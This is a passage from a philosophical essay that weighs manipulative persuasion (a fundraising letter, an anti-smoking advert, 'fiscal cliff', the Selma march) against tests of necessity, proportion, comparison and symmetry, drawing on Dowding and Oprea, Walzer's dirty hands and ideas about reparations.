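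Speakers can make almost any method count as necessary by describing their aim narrowly enough. The fundraiser doesn't need the manipulative letter to pay for medicine, since the plain version does that, but she may need it to raise £60,000 by Easter. Requiring that a method be necessary can also be too strict in minor cases. Cohen's host, who laughed too hard at a nervous guest's joke, could have put the guest at ease by introducing him to someone, but it would be absurd to say the host should have tried that first.

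Proportion is about whether the good result is large enough to justify the harm, taking account of how likely each is. A common mistake is to compare the manipulative method with doing nothing. Suppose the fundraiser improves her plain letter so that it would raise £55,000, and suppose the manipulative one would give 5,000 people a bad evening:

| Compared with | Extra money raised | Extra money per bad evening |
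|---|---|---|
| No letter | £60,000 | £12 |
| The original plain letter | £20,000 | £4 |
| The improved plain letter | £5,000 | £1 |

Only the last comparison measures what she gains by manipulating people instead of writing to them honestly. More work on the honest letter weakens her case for the manipulative one, so a fundraiser who wants to send the manipulative letter has a motive not to try very hard on the honest one.

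A test of proportion alone also permits too much, unless it rules out some harms entirely or gives more weight to deliberate harms. If we count only lives, it would allow a surgeon to secretly kill one patient to save four others.

### Comparing alternatives and switching sides

Dowding and Oprea suggest two further conditions. The comparative condition is that a method should not be more manipulative than the most likely alternative. They apply it to supermarkets that sell their eye-level shelves to the highest bidder. A government that reserved those shelves for healthy food would still steer shoppers without telling them, but it would replace a practice that already steers them.

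The result depends on which alternative the speaker compares the method with. A charity that faked its photographs last year could correctly describe a letter that makes readers feel undeserved guilt as an improvement, but it could also send a plain letter.

The symmetry condition is that people should judge manipulation by the same standards whoever does it. Dowding and Oprea apply it to governments and companies. Mark White had argued that manipulation by business is less objectionable than manipulation by government, partly because customers expect it from business and are on their guard, whereas they expect better from their government. Dowding and Oprea reply that people can only avoid a nudge if they notice it, and that manipulation is still manipulation even if its targets have learned to resist it. White still has a point about harm, since people on their guard will probably suffer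 less of it.

A speaker can extend the condition to her opponents by imagining them using the same method. Baiasu and Loriaux, following Bok, note in *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations* that even people who think they have good reasons to lie don't want others to lie to them. The fundraiser could imagine her parents getting an equally upsetting letter from a charity whose treatment doesn't work. If she would object to the letter making them feel guilty, as well as to the useless treatment, she has found something wrong with her own letter.

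Switching sides can mislead her too. A detective may trick a kidnapper into revealing where a child is, even though it would be wrong for the kidnapper to trick the detective, because their aims are so different. Dowding and Oprea allow for this by applying the same standards to everyone but letting one of those standards be how much good the method does. But nearly everybody who manipulates people for a cause believes that the cause is good.

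### Four cases

The table applies the tests to the fundraising letter, California's anti-smoking advert, Bernanke's phrase "fiscal cliff" and the march from Selma. The entry for "fiscal cliff" rests on Stanley's assumption that Bernanke knew people would misunderstand him.

| Test | Fundraising letter | Anti-smoking advert | "Fiscal cliff" | Selma march |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public defence | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
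| Full disclosure | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Passes |
| Consent beforehand | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Informed endorsement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Passes |
| Necessity | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | Passes |
| Proportion | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Passes |
| Less manipulative than the alternative | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Passes |
| Same standard for opponents | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Passes |

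If the fundraiser's letter saves six children who would otherwise die, proportion is the only test it clearly passes. This is partly because the proportion test counts the children fully, while the consent and endorsement tests depend only on the readers. If she also had to defend the letter to the children's parents, some would surely tell her to post it. Whether the letter is necessary is unclear, because she hasn't found out how much a better honest letter would raise. The letter is still more manipulative than the plain version, regardless of how much either raises.

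The health department could publicly defend its advert as using the tobacco industry's methods against it, and the wilting cigarette would still be funny. Officials could also admit that they were playing on male vanity, but they might not want to disclose that they cast young men so that viewers would overestimate the risk. Whether the advert is more manipulative than the alternative depends on the viewer, since it may replace the industry's influence on one smoker and add to the pressures on another. The officials would also object if a tobacco company exaggerated how much weight people gain when they quit, so they would have to argue that better health justifies their own exaggeration, as Wilkinson suggests it might.

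Bernanke's phrase "fiscal cliff" fails the necessity test because "austerity crisis" would have been alarming and accurate. It does badly on the symmetry test because it was just as useful to people with the opposite worry. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reports that Senator Rand Paul had already used it in a 2011 open letter complaining that a deal to raise the debt ceiling only slowed the country from 80 miles an hour to 60 as it went over the edge. Common Dreams (2012) explains that the image is frightening because people picture the economy as a car out of control with everyone inside. Buchanan describes a countdown clock to the cliff that the US Chamber of Commerce paid for on a Washington television station, and he thought it was keeping the public worked up for political advantage. Anyone who excuses Bernanke because fear gets attention has to consider whether the same excuse covers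 the clock.

If Stanley is wrong about what Bernanke knew, several of these results change. Bernanke could then disclose without embarrassment that he said "cliff" because the cuts would all start at once and he wanted Congress to act. But the phrase would still fail the necessity test.

The Selma marches fail only the consent test, because the sheriff and the state troopers would never have agreed to help King expose them. This seems a good reason not to require consent from everyone a method affects. The marchers' consent matters much more, since they risked being beaten. The marches pass the symmetry test because King's opponents were also free to march peacefully and see whether anyone attacked them.

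A speaker can't settle the matter by counting how many tests the method passes. Several of the tests overlap, so the letter fails both public defence and full disclosure for much the same reason. Proportion is also the only test in which the six lives have much weight.

### Dirty hands

The fundraiser may apply all these tests honestly, rightly conclude that she should send the manipulative letter, and still wrong her readers by sending it. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, calls this the problem of dirty hands, a phrase he adapted from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the idea back to Machiavelli.

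Walzer imagines a newly elected leader who believes that torture is always wrong, but who orders the torture of a rebel who probably knows where terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings. In a milder case, a candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer thinks each may do the right thing and still be guilty of a moral wrong. He wants the candidate to make the deal but also to be a man who has scruples about it, and he says we know such a politician "by his dirty hands."

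Many consequentialists find this confused. If the act was right, they say, there is nothing to be guilty of. Hare thought a good person would still feel guilty, and that this guilt is useful because it stops people from breaking good rules too easily. Walzer replies that people are unlikely to keep feeling guilty once they believe guilt is merely useful. A fundraiser who was sure she had done nothing wrong would have to regard her own guilt as undeserved, like the guilt she caused her readers.

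Walzer doesn't think private suffering is enough, either. He attributes to the sociologist Max Weber the idea of a tragic hero who does terrible things for the public good and suffers for them in his own conscience. But the hero decides how much he suffers. A fundraiser could tell her colleagues every year that she feels guilty about her manipulative letters and keep sending them.

Walzer prefers the view he finds in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill for their cause and accept execution for doing so. He compares this with civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. He admits that politicians seldom have anyone to punish them for breaking moral rules. Such punishment is easier to arrange at a charity, where the fundraiser could tell the trustees what she had done and let them decide whether she should keep writing its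 appeals.

She may also owe her readers reparations. Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make them. Irving can easily do this, at least for the frightened neighbour. Once the bomb is safe, he can tell her that her fear was understandable and that he made her feel worse than she deserved.

The fundraiser's case is more difficult. Her letter brought in 1,200 donors at £50 each, where the plain letter would have brought in 800, and she can't tell which 400 gave because of the extra guilt. She could offer all 1,200 their money back. But if 400 accepted, the charity would lose the extra £20,000 she manipulated donors to raise, and children would go without medicine so that she could make amends.

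It would be better for her to admit what she did in a second letter, as a deontologist might ask, and to send it to every household, including those that gave nothing. Readers could then decide whether to forgive her, which they can't do until they know what happened. Walzer allows that the victims of a justified wrong might absolve the person who committed it when they see the good result, but he denies that the result alone absolves that person.

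Such a letter would probably reduce next year's donations. If she owes her readers that letter, she should subtract the loss from the £20,000 before she decides whether to manipulate them.
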